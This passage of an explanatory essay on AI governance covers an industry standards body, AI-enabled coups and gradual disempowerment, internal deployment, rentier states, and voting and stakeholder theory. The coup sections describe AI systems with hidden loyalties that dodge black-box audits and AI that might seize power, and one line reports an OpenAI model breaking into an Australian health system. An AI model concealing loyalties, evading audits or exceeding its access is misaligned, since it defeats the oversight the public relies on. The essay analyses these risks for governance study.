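Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day or so. Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. TechCentral notes that Hassabis didn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

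The final stage of that plan would have required a developer to get approval from people it didn't appoint. The version now in preparation is weaker. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a body without government oversight that the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

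Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies now plan a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. As of 28 September, the companies had not said what the authority could do to a developer that broke its rules.

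Even without penalties, common standards could make it easier to compare companies' tests, and a developer that released a model after failing a published test would have to explain why. Certified auditors could also carry out the external audits that AI companies promised in the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. But a company that can leave the authority, or release a model against its advice, still makes the final decision. Three large developers writing the rules might also choose tests that suit their own models and burden smaller competitors.

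Stan reports that Bill Gates has said self-regulation isn't enough for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. In July, when the FINRA model still seemed likely to get government backing, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the model's effectiveness would depend on design choices. The most important choices now seem to be who appoints the authority's board and whether a developer may release an AI model that fails the authority's tests.

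## How AI could reduce the number of people rulers depend on

OpenAI's employees were able to reverse Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 because the company could not run without them. Governments also depend on people who can refuse to work. Some researchers fear that AI will end this dependence, so that a ruler could stay in power with far fewer supporters and would have little reason to care how everyone else lives.

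### Why rulers have needed so many people

Rulers need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and workers to produce wealth they can tax. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need may do more than elections to make governments serve their populations. Needing skilled workers gave states a reason to build schools, and needing a motivated army gave them a reason to extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education while they were autocracies, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn them into democracies two generations later.

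People who do a government's work can also refuse to do it. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, and several military commanders refused orders. Their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.)

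Workers who refuse to cooperate have less effect when AI can do their work instead. If people do all of a government's work and 30% of them strike, the government loses 30% of its work. If AI does 95% of the work and 30% of the people doing the rest strike, the government loses 1.5%.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on a much smaller group of people they have to please, which could help them stay in power for a very long time.

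Suppose a ruler of a million people needs the support of 50,000 soldiers, police and officials. She can spend $20 million on hospitals, which are worth $1,000 to each person, or divide the money among her supporters, who would get only $400 each. She can also spend $300 million on schools that raise workers' output by $1 billion, of which she collects 40%, or $400 million, in tax. Then AI takes over most jobs, and she needs only 500 supporters. Dividing the $20 million would now give each of them $40,000, far more than the hospitals are worth to them. The same schools would raise output by only $100 million and bring her $40 million in tax, less than they cost.

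| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters the ruler needs | 50,000 | 500 |
| Cash for each supporter if she builds no hospitals | $400 | $40,000 |
| Value of the hospitals to each supporter | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Extra tax from the $300 million schools | $400 million | $40 million |

Before automation, the ruler's supporters prefer the hospitals to cash, and the schools pay for themselves. After automation, they prefer cash, and the schools lose $260 million. The hospitals would still be worth $1 billion to the population as a whole, but the ruler no longer has a selfish reason to build them.

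In a democracy, an election removes a president only if soldiers, police and officials refuse to help the loser stay. Replacing soldiers with machines doesn't change how many votes a president needs to win. But if the machines would help a losing president stay, W, the number of people a ruler depends on, could fall from tens of millions of voters to the few people who control the machines.

Automation could also weaken supporters who have power of their own, such as the generals in Jessica Weeks's objection to selectorate theory. A general has much less to bargain with if the troops are machines controlled by the president.

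### A coup, a lost incentive or a gradual decline

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company carry out a coup with a very small group, even in an established democracy. The AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to a single leader. Some systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the public while serving someone else. And a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves, which would give them a large advantage in planning, persuasion and weapons research.

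The leader of an ordinary coup has to keep rewarding the people who helped him, but a leader with advanced AI could replace even them. Forethought acknowledges that this would require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, including robots that could fully replace human soldiers.

AI could lead rulers to lose interest in their people even without a coup. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies invest in people largely because people bring in taxes and profits, and that if AI brings in the money instead, investing in people will no longer be profitable. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

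Some human jobs might survive because customers prefer a person. For example, parents may always want human teachers for their children. Drago and Laine reply that the government would still lose its financial reason to fund schools.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence even if nobody plans it. In their scenario, companies and governments hand work to AI because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. As wages fall, people have less to spend, so businesses do less to meet their wants. AI companies grow richer and use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. Elections may continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft and interpret laws that few people can understand.

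These accounts differ over who ends up in charge. After a coup, a handful of people hold nearly all the power. Under the intelligence curse, power belongs mostly to the states and companies that earn money from AI. Gradual disempowerment could leave even presidents and chief executives unable to direct events. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it.

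The remedies also differ. A generous welfare state would not stop a plot, nor would stopping one restore the government's interest in schools.

Each account depends on AI continuing to replace people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted AI progress. A war, a financial crisis, or unrest among people who had lost their jobs could interrupt that progress.

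*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power alone does not prove permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts that outcome also has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. The coup scenario offers the clearest explanation, because it identifies the people whose refusal would no longer matter. The slower scenarios need an explanation of why voters would let their influence disappear over years or decades.

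### AI systems used only inside a company

A company can gain power from an AI system without selling it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Developers can use their most advanced systems before anyone else, and they may never release some of them. By 2024, Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. If AI speeds up a company's research, the company can build its next system sooner, whereas selling the AI would give competitors the same help.

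Outsiders can learn about a released model by using it, but they can't do that with a model used only inside a company. Stix and colleagues therefore worry that a company could build up enough power to disrupt democratic government before anyone outside noticed. Cancelling a release does not remove this danger. OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra kept the model from the public, but didn't by itself stop OpenAI's staff from using it.

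Internal deployment could also weaken employees as a check on executives. If AI did most of the research, executives could let employees go without seriously slowing the work.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set rules for who may use powerful internal systems and create a board to oversee that use. They also want companies to tell selected government agencies what the systems can do. Some laws may already apply to internal use. They examined more than 20 American and European laws, both passed and proposed, and in most of them the word "deploy" could be read to include it.

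Governments can have privileged access too. Forethought reports that a recent American executive order gives parts of the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Early access may help officials prepare for new dangers, but it also gives them up to a month with abilities that the legislature and the courts may lack.

### What happened in oil-rich countries

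Of today's governments, those of oil-rich countries come closest to not needing their people's taxes. Political scientists call a country a rentier state when most of its income comes from selling a resource. Drago and Laine put oil's share of government revenue at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold if taxes on AI companies push other countries' budgets towards the Norwegian or Saudi pattern.

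Norway shows why revenue shares alone are a poor warning sign. It has a sovereign wealth fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. It was already a stable democracy with capable, honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

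Autocracies with similar oil wealth can also treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

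Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's ruler faced such a threat and built a welfare state. Their argument fits selectorate theory, in which a leader may buy off potential rebels with public goods. It also suggests that the source of a government's money matters less than whether people can threaten the government.

Drago and Laine accept the finding but doubt that it would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI. Surveillance could reveal a revolt before it began, and armed drones could defeat it. A ruler who had shared the wealth out of fear of revolt could then stop sharing it.

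Some other evidence for the resource curse is weaker. Drago and Laine point to the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals while nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But minerals still in the ground bring in no revenue, and the World Bank attributes much of the country's hardship to conflict and political upheaval.

Political scientists also dispute whether oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make them more autocratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries and kept far more of the revenue.

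If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger from AI may depend on how much of the revenue reaches governments. That creates a problem for *Position* (2026), which argues that governments should pass a "token tax" on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax could pay for welfare, but a government that relied on it for revenue would be as independent of its people as one that relies on oil. *Position* also overstates its case by including Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

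Oil is an imperfect guide to AI. An oil-rich ruler still needs human soldiers and officials, and the oil will eventually run out, which gives him a reason to develop other industries. AI could replace the soldiers and officials too, and it will not run out. But most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, which had democratic institutions long before it had AI. Norway's experience with oil gives some hope that those institutions could survive a new source of wealth, provided that AI does not weaken them in other ways.

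### Why people might keep their leverage

One reason for optimism is that rulers have rivals. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of Forethought's work on coups, discussed this with the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost out to rivals with a different system. Companies competing to build AI could also watch one another for signs of a plot. Hadshar replied that this protection would disappear if one country came to dominate the rest. Rival powers might also use AI to enforce a permanent agreement dividing the world between them.

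Racing to stay ahead of a rival could concentrate power at home. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if the United States built a superintelligent AI powerful enough to defeat other states, the people controlling it could probably overcome democratic checks too. The need for speed and secrecy would also keep the public out of the decision. They assume, as supporters of a race do, that such an AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If the advantage were smaller, the danger at home would probably be smaller too.

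Even lasting rivalry among rulers might not help ordinary people much. If ten rulers each needed only 500 supporters, they might stop one another from ruling the world but still neglect their own populations.

AI also depends on people who make chips, build data centres and keep the electricity running. In late 1978, striking oil workers helped bring down the shah of Iran, even though oil revenue had made his government less dependent on taxes. Workers in the AI supply chain could have similar leverage. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) discusses tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience and rarely write down, as another obstacle to full automation.

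Drago and Laine expect better robots to reduce the need for human workers over time. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and could eventually cost less than $1. Even before then, the workers still needed might bargain mainly for themselves. A few thousand chip engineers could win high pay and political influence without helping people whose work was no longer needed.

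Voters could act while they still have power. Qureshi suggested to Hadshar that people in a democracy would be outraged if anyone tried to take away rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar agreed that Americans probably wouldn't lose the vote. She fears instead that parties would use biased AI to choose candidates acceptable to the big technology companies, who would then compete to offer voters the most generous handouts. People might become richer while a small group decided foreign policy and how to use AI.

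Her scenario is possible, but voters would have to keep accepting those candidates in successive elections. A new party could still campaign against the technology companies, and soldiers and officials would still have to respect the result if it won. Voters therefore have good reason to press for safeguards before governments automate those jobs. Drago and Laine add that competition could discourage a country from taxing AI heavily to support its people, because it might fall behind countries that didn't.

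Wider access to AI could also make citizens stronger. Hadshar thinks AI tools might help large numbers of people organise quickly, giving the majority more power than ever before. But people planning a coup could use the same tools. A citizen with one AI assistant has far less power than a government running millions of copies, even if both use the same model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that wider access also makes dangerous uses harder to monitor.

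*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian governments less secure. These governments control people partly by threatening punishment, which may not work on an autonomous AI system. Automation would also create many unemployed and angry citizens. But if AI systems became impossible to control, an autocrat might lose power to them instead of to the public. Forethought also considers the possibility that AI systems help a coup succeed and later seize power for themselves.

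### Sharing access, checking loyalties and obeying the law

Forethought's main remedy for exclusive access is to let several independent groups use the most powerful systems. Which groups should have access depends on what a system can do. Strategic advice is useful to almost everyone, so Forethought would usually share it widely. Systems that can find software vulnerabilities should go first to the people who protect important networks. Military systems are too dangerous to share widely, but several government bodies should oversee them, and no single person should command enough of them to stage a coup.

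Forethought also opposes merging frontier AI development into a single project unless other dangers make it necessary. A single project could be safer in some ways, since it would face less pressure to race and might protect its models better from theft. But nobody outside it would have comparable AI to check its work with. Several competing companies can check one another, though having more of them raises the risk that one will release something harmful.

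Auditors could look for hidden loyalties before a company or government deploys an AI system. Forethought wants independent auditors to examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Simply questioning the finished model appears inadequate, because the auditing methods in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) detected few of the loyalties the researchers had deliberately created.

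Audits can also shift power between groups. Hadshar gives the example of a well-meaning company that secretly builds an off switch into its AI in case the government misuses it. An audit that removed the switch would make a company coup less likely but a government coup easier. Who appoints the auditors therefore matters, and Forethought favours sharing information with the legislature, including members of all the major parties.

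Another proposal is to train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes the version developed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who compare AI systems to human agents acting for someone else. They think an advanced AI system should have a duty to obey the law even when told otherwise, just as an employee does. An automated army could then refuse an unlawful order, as the South Korean commanders did.

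The difficulty is deciding what the law requires. The commanders in Seoul had to act months before South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled on the president's declaration of martial law. An AI system would have faced the same uncertainty, and its copies might all have made the same mistake. Forethought also warns that a government might train military AI to obey both the law and the head of state without saying which comes first.

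Human laws may also leave gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when one person does them but damaging when large numbers of AI systems do them quickly. Many laws depend on what a person intended, a test that is hard to apply to a machine. Governments would have to write new rules for these cases, and a ruler who controlled the legislature could write them to suit herself.

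Automated officials could be easier to monitor than human ones, because AI systems can keep detailed records of what they do. Forethought proposes requiring the American government to log its use of AI and automatically reporting suspicious activity to courts or congressional committees. AI companies often can't do this monitoring themselves, since government contracts may forbid them to keep any data.

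A determined leader could try to remove all these safeguards. Forethought replies that removing them becomes harder once several institutions understand and depend on them, and that some leaders will never attempt a coup if they see no clear opportunity.

Even an AI workforce that always obeyed the law would not restore all the leverage people had lost over their rulers. Human workers can strike over low wages or bad schools, and soldiers may hesitate to fire on their neighbours even when the law allows it. Law-following AI would refuse to help a president ignore an election, but it would carry out a lawful decision to close the schools.

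## Voters, affected people and organised stakeholders

Anyone who wants more people to control AI has to say which people. Even a vote on that question, which seems a fair way to settle it, requires somebody to choose the voters first.

Suppose OpenAI promised to put its next release to a vote. It could invite its customers, all American adults or everyone on Earth, and these groups might vote differently. It could hold an earlier vote to choose the electorate, but someone would have to choose the voters for that one too, and the same problem would recur endlessly. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Arrhenius's *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* describes it as one of several problems about who belongs in an electorate. Others concern how much knowledge a voter needs, and whether proxies could represent those who can't take part, such as future generations.

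*Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) uses Northern Ireland as a practical example. When Britain partitioned Ireland in 1921, most people on the island wanted self-government, while most people in the six counties that became Northern Ireland wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. Whoever drew the border therefore largely decided the result of any later vote. In 1998 voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement in separate referendums. Voters in Great Britain had no referendum, although the agreement committed their government too.

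### Being affected, being bound and having more at stake

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. An OpenAI model broke into an Australian health system, so by this principle that system's patients should have had a say in how OpenAI tested its models.

The philosopher Robert Goodin defended a very broad version of this principle in 2007. Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. If a company's customers voted to release a model only in Japan, the people with an interest in the choice would include Brazilians who would have gained from a release in Brazil, as well as Japanese people. Goodin would therefore include everyone whom any possible option might affect, which for many decisions is nearly everyone in the world.

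But affecting someone doesn't always give that person a right to vote on what you do. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, four men propose to the same woman. Her answer may change all their lives, yet none of them should get a vote on it. A company may lose sales when a competitor releases a better model, but few people would let it vote on the release. Defenders of the principle can reply that only certain interests count, but then they need to say which ones, and they can't settle that by a vote either.

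The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone bound by a rule. It explains why people who must obey a country's laws should help choose its legislature, and why Nozick's suitors get no vote. But it leaves out people whom a decision badly harms without binding them. The Australian patients were not subject to any OpenAI rule when the company's model reached their health system. The principle also assumes that someone has already decided which body makes the rules and on what subjects.

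Some theorists interpret the all-subjected principle more broadly. Arash Abizadeh argues that a state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so foreigners should have a say in them. On that reading, the principle could also include most of the world's people.

Another answer is to keep the electorate as it is and limit what it may do to outsiders. Australians would get no vote on OpenAI's testing, but OpenAI would have to prevent harm to them or compensate them for it. This works well for a clear injury, such as a stolen medical record, but less well for a small chance of a disaster, because someone still has to decide how large a chance is acceptable.

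Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. A person's stake is how much the choice between the options matters to her interests, in her whole life and not only her finances. Feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself give her a stake. Equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. People with no stake get no formal power, and a person decides alone on matters that concern only her, such as what to believe.

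Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that when stakes are very unequal, weighting votes by stake shows people more respect than equal votes do, because equal votes let people with little to lose overrule those with a lot to lose. Weighted votes have precedents, such as shareholders voting in proportion to their shares, although shares reflect only a financial stake.

Somebody has to measure the stakes, and whoever does so could decide the result before anyone votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey tie the measurement to a theory of social justice, so people who disagree about justice will probably disagree about the weights too. They reply that stakes are how much a decision matters to someone, and that we often know this roughly without knowing which option she prefers. This is less true of a general-purpose AI model than of a plan to close a village school, because even the model's developer may not know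 whom it will harm.

In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby also want to weight votes, but they think Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method faces serious objections. They instead defend the Independent Proportionality Criterion, which they think fits better with personal autonomy, the usual moral basis of the all-affected principle.

### Who would have a say in a frontier release

The three approaches give different answers when a company is deciding whether to release a frontier model.

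| Group | Say if being affected is enough | Say if only being bound counts | Influence in proportion to stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Yes | Yes, on the terms they must accept | Small for casual users, larger for those who depend on the model |
| Non-users | Yes, if the model could expose their data or disrupt services | Usually no | Depends on the risk to them |
| Workers whose jobs the model could replace | Yes | Usually no | Large |
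| Foreigners | Yes, wherever the effects reach | Only if the rules apply to them | The same as for residents with equal stakes |
| Children | Yes | Yes, where the rules bind them | Large, through trustees |
| Future people | Yes, if the effects last | Not yet | Possibly enormous, through trustees |

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let trustees act for people who can't represent themselves. They would set a minimum level of competence, using a publicly defensible test such as age, and treat everyone above it equally. They reject extra votes for experts, who they think should have to persuade the other voters.

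Brighouse and Fleurbaey would not give parents extra votes on major political issues as trustees for their children. Parents know what their child needs now, but they may be no better than other adults at judging children's long-term political interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would therefore have the whole electorate represent children, and they see an even stronger case for doing this with future generations.

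Giving future people separate trustees could also let those trustees outvote living people. If a release affected 100 living people by 1 unit each and 10,000 future people by 0.1 each, the trustees would hold 1,000 of the 1,100 votes. Spreading those votes over the living electorate avoids this, but leaves future people with only the goodwill of living voters to protect them.

### Sixty small gains and forty large losses

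Suppose releasing an AI model would benefit 60 people by 1 unit each and harm 40 people by 3 units each. With equal votes, the release passes 60–40, even though it does 120 units of harm and only 60 of good. If votes are weighted by how much each person stands to gain or lose, it fails 120–60.

Low turnout can produce the second result without any weighting. If all 40 opponents vote and more than a third of the 60 supporters stay at home, the release fails. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make the same point about a 40% minority. But people may also stay at home because they are busy, ill or badly informed.

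Even if nobody's interests change, a stakeholder panel could approve or reject the same release depending on who allots the seats. Suppose users favour the release and the other groups oppose it. If the developer gives one seat each to business customers, individual subscribers, app makers, displaced workers and hospital patients, the release passes 3–2. If a regulator gives all users a single seat, and one each to workers, patients and local residents, it fails 3–1.

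Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general result about weighted votes. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be a function that can give extra importance to people who are badly off. In a choice between x and y, each person's vote has the weight:

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

If everyone votes for the option that better serves their interests, x wins exactly when the sum of f(Iᵢ(x)) over all voters is greater than the sum of f(Iᵢ(y)). The votes for x add up to what its supporters would gain from it, and the votes for y add up to what the others would lose.

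The choice of f can change the outcome. Suppose 60 rich people would each go from 97 to 100, and 40 poor people would each go from 4 to 1. If every unit counts equally, the release passes by 180 votes to 120. If f is the square root, each rich person's vote weighs about 0.15 and each poor person's weighs 1, so the release fails with about 9 votes for and 40 against.

Weights also prevent majority cycles, in which every option loses to another in a majority vote. In this example, three people compare three plans for a model. One of them, a competitor, would most like no release, but would rather face a rushed product than a well-tested one.

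| | Release now | Release after more tests | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hospital patient | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Competitor | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 12 | 11 |

With equal votes, releasing now beats waiting for tests 2–1, waiting beats never releasing 2–1, and never releasing beats releasing now 2–1. Whichever plan the three voters choose, a majority prefers another. With weighted votes, waiting beats releasing now 10–2 and beats never releasing 3–2, so it wins.

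The patient's vote has a weight of 10 in the first contest and 1 in the second. Stakes therefore need measuring separately for every pair of options, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit could be tedious. They offer proportionality as a guide rather than a ready-made method.

### How stakeholders differ from voters

A voter has an equal, formal vote in a political community. A stakeholder is a person or organisation with something to gain or lose from a decision, whether or not they have a vote on it. One person can be both, but the two roles give her different kinds of power.

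| | Voters | Stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits them | The law, usually by age and citizenship or residence | Usually whoever runs the consultation |
| How their voices count | One vote each | By seats, expertise, money or access |
| Whom they answer to | Nobody, if the ballot is secret | Often the members, employers or funders they represent |
| Whether they can remove the decision-maker | Yes, together, in a fair election | Usually not, unless their seats carry that power |

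Stakeholders without a vote are outside the selectorate, but they can still influence a leader who needs something they control, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

Even a stakeholder with a vote may have no power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a group in which one person has one vote and three people have two votes each. Any two of those three hold a majority, four of the seven votes, so the person with one vote can never change the result. A company could give a patients' representative the single vote on a panel like this and truthfully say that patients had a vote.

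American law also shows how hard it is to list a company's stakeholders. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) examines 32 state laws that let directors consider interests other than those of shareholders. Employees and customers appear in 31 of them, local communities in 22 and the environment in only two. Fourteen also let directors consider anyone or anything else they find relevant.

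Bebchuk and Tallarita ask whether a company that moves a factory should treat the workers it will hire as stakeholders, as well as those it will dismiss, and whether a company that expands should include its competitors' employees. An AI developer faces similar questions. A model that replaces translators in one country may give people in another their first affordable translations. The law lets the developer's directors decide whether either group matters.

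### Why five firms can outlobby a thousand people

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake per member often organises better than a large group with more at stake in total.

Suppose a weak safety rule would be worth 20 to each of five firms and would cost 1,000 people 0.2 each. In total, the firms would gain 100 and the people would lose 200. A lobbying campaign costs 15, and it will succeed unless the other side pays for an equally large one. Any one firm could pay for the whole campaign and still be 5 better off. If the five firms share the cost, each pays 3.

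The 1,000 people could match that campaign for only 0.015 each, and each would save 0.2. But one person's 0.015 will rarely decide whether the campaign goes ahead, and she benefits from a successful campaign even if she pays nothing. If most people reason this way, nobody opposes the firms, even though the people may understand the rule and care about it. Someone would also have to find and contact all 1,000 people, while the five firms probably know one another already and can easily see who hasn't paid.

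Olson thought large groups could overcome this by offering members benefits outsiders couldn't get, such as insurance or strike pay, or by making membership compulsory. His theory doesn't easily explain why people join a campaign out of conviction. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) describes food couriers and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who organised against the algorithms that managed them. They worked with researchers, unions and community groups, but had limited success.

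If the same 1,000 people could vote on the rule, they would easily outvote the owners of five firms. Equal votes protect a large group whose members each lose a little, but they may not protect a smaller group whose members each lose a lot, like the 40 people in the earlier example. Lobbying gives small groups a better chance, but it helps the five firms as readily as it helps 40 workers about to lose their jobs.

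Brighouse and Fleurbaey list the extra leverage of organised groups, along with threats and bribes, as an illegitimate source of power. But they accept that preventing it altogether would damage freedom of association.

### Whom AI consultations and standards bodies hear

Standards bodies turn broad legal duties into detailed technical requirements. Under the European Union's AI Act, civil society groups are supposed to represent the public in this work. Cohen and Suzor cite several critics who found that industry has historically dominated these bodies, and that members focus on technical solutions. Smaller groups often lack the money and expertise to take part, and newcomers have to learn procedures that established members already know.

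Companies' own consultations are often narrow. In interviews that Cohen and Suzor cite, people who work in AI described quick requests for comments on a limited question, such as the design of an interface, rather than early discussions about what to build. Groups outside the companies often had to rely on personal contacts or a public scandal to get a response. Companies also paid more attention to groups that brought in a lot of revenue.

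Opening the process to everyone doesn't necessarily solve this. Cohen and Suzor cite research on two online consultations, Decide Madrid and vTaiwan, where well-connected citizens learned to exploit the rules and the same people kept influencing the results. Most of this evidence comes from interviews and case studies, so it is better at showing how some groups gain influence than at measuring how much they have.

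The stated purpose of a stakeholder body can also limit what its members discuss. In June 2026 the British government and BCS, the professional body for computing, launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026), it aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow through responsible adoption. A group that thinks some systems should not be in use at all may find it hard to say so there.

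### The case for stakeholder seats

Affected people may know about harms that developers and experts miss. In the opinion piece *Society bears AI risks. It must have a say in AI governance* (2026), Upreti argues that this knowledge is especially useful when an AI system treats a language group or a local tradition badly. A developer in California may never test whether a medical chatbot misunderstands a regional Indian word for chest pain, but a patient would notice immediately. Patients could report such a mistake without a seat on any board. A seat would help more with questions that come before testing, such as whose errors the company is willing to tolerate.

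Seats can also protect a minority with a lot to lose. If the 40 people in the earlier example had a veto, they could stop the release or demand compensation. Compensating them for their losses of 3 each would cost 120, more than the 60 that everyone else stands to gain, so no deal would be possible and the release would rightly fail. If they stood to lose only 1 each, the winners could pay them 40 in total and still be 20 better off.

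Germany has the best-known example of stakeholder seats. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* points out that German companies have had workers on their boards for 75 years without becoming uncompetitive. In the largest companies, employees hold half the seats on the supervisory board, but shareholders can effectively choose the chair, who has an extra vote to break ties. Workers therefore get information and a real chance to persuade, but united shareholders can still outvote them. The workers on the board also represent the company's employees, who may favour a profitable product that harms people elsewhere.

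One Project, an advocacy group, wants to go further and give the public a controlling share in large AI companies. It argues that rules alone are vulnerable to capture, in which an industry gains control of the people who are supposed to oversee it. Its example is American broadcasting, where stations received the use of public airwaves in return for serving the public interest. Their duties did become much weaker, but One Project overstates the change when it says that lobbying destroyed every meaningful obligation. Stations still have to offer rival election candidates equal airtime. Stakeholder seats are also vulnerable to capture, since a charity that depends on an AI company's donations may be reluctant to vote against that company's products.

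### Leaders who must serve everyone

Instead of giving stakeholders seats, a company can promise that its leaders will consider everyone's interests. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, issued a statement committing its members to run their companies "for the benefit of all stakeholders". Bebchuk and Tallarita found that most of the chief executives who signed it had not asked their boards for approval, which suggests the executives didn't expect the commitment to change much.

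Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that such promises make leaders less accountable. A chief executive who has to serve only shareholders can't easily excuse a falling share price, but one who also has to serve workers, customers and the environment can defend almost any decision by saying that it helped one of them. Shareholders lose some control over her, and the other groups gain none, because they still can't dismiss or sue her.

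To support this, they cite a study they did with Kobi Kastiel of more than 100 company sales in states whose laws allow or require directors to consider stakeholders. Company leaders negotiated gains for shareholders and for themselves, but generally used none of their bargaining power to protect employees, suppliers, local communities or the environment. The researchers found no difference between the two kinds of law.

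The economist Colin Mayer objects that leaders often have to make hard choices without a clear answer, so the difficulty of balancing interests is no reason to give up on it. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that even a leader who could balance everyone's interests perfectly would have little incentive to do so if only shareholders affected her pay and job. Mayer also expects a legal duty to stakeholders to change what business leaders consider normal. Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt this, because the new norm would conflict with those incentives and outsiders could rarely tell whether a leader was following it.

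This criticism applies to the public benefit status of Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives affected people no vote. The part about shareholders losing control matters less here, because ordinary shareholders already have little control over either company.

If stakeholders such as workers or patients elected directors, they could replace any who ignored them. But Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that the majority could outvote each group's directors, and that a board whose members have conflicting aims might become deadlocked. A deadlock would at least stop any release that needed the board's approval.

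Bebchuk and Tallarita would rather protect stakeholders through laws, such as consumer protection rules and carbon taxes. They fear that trust in corporate goodwill will delay these laws. But the five firms in Olson's example can lobby legislators too, and this approach also depends on whether voters can hold those legislators to account.

### A public right to challenge decisions

People can also influence a decision by challenging it after someone else has made it. Cohen and Suzor want AI governance to be publicly contestable, meaning outsiders can challenge decisions they think are against the public interest, and those in charge have to respond.

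This avoids part of the boundary problem, since nobody has to list everyone affected in advance. A patient whose records an AI agent exposed could come forward once she found out.

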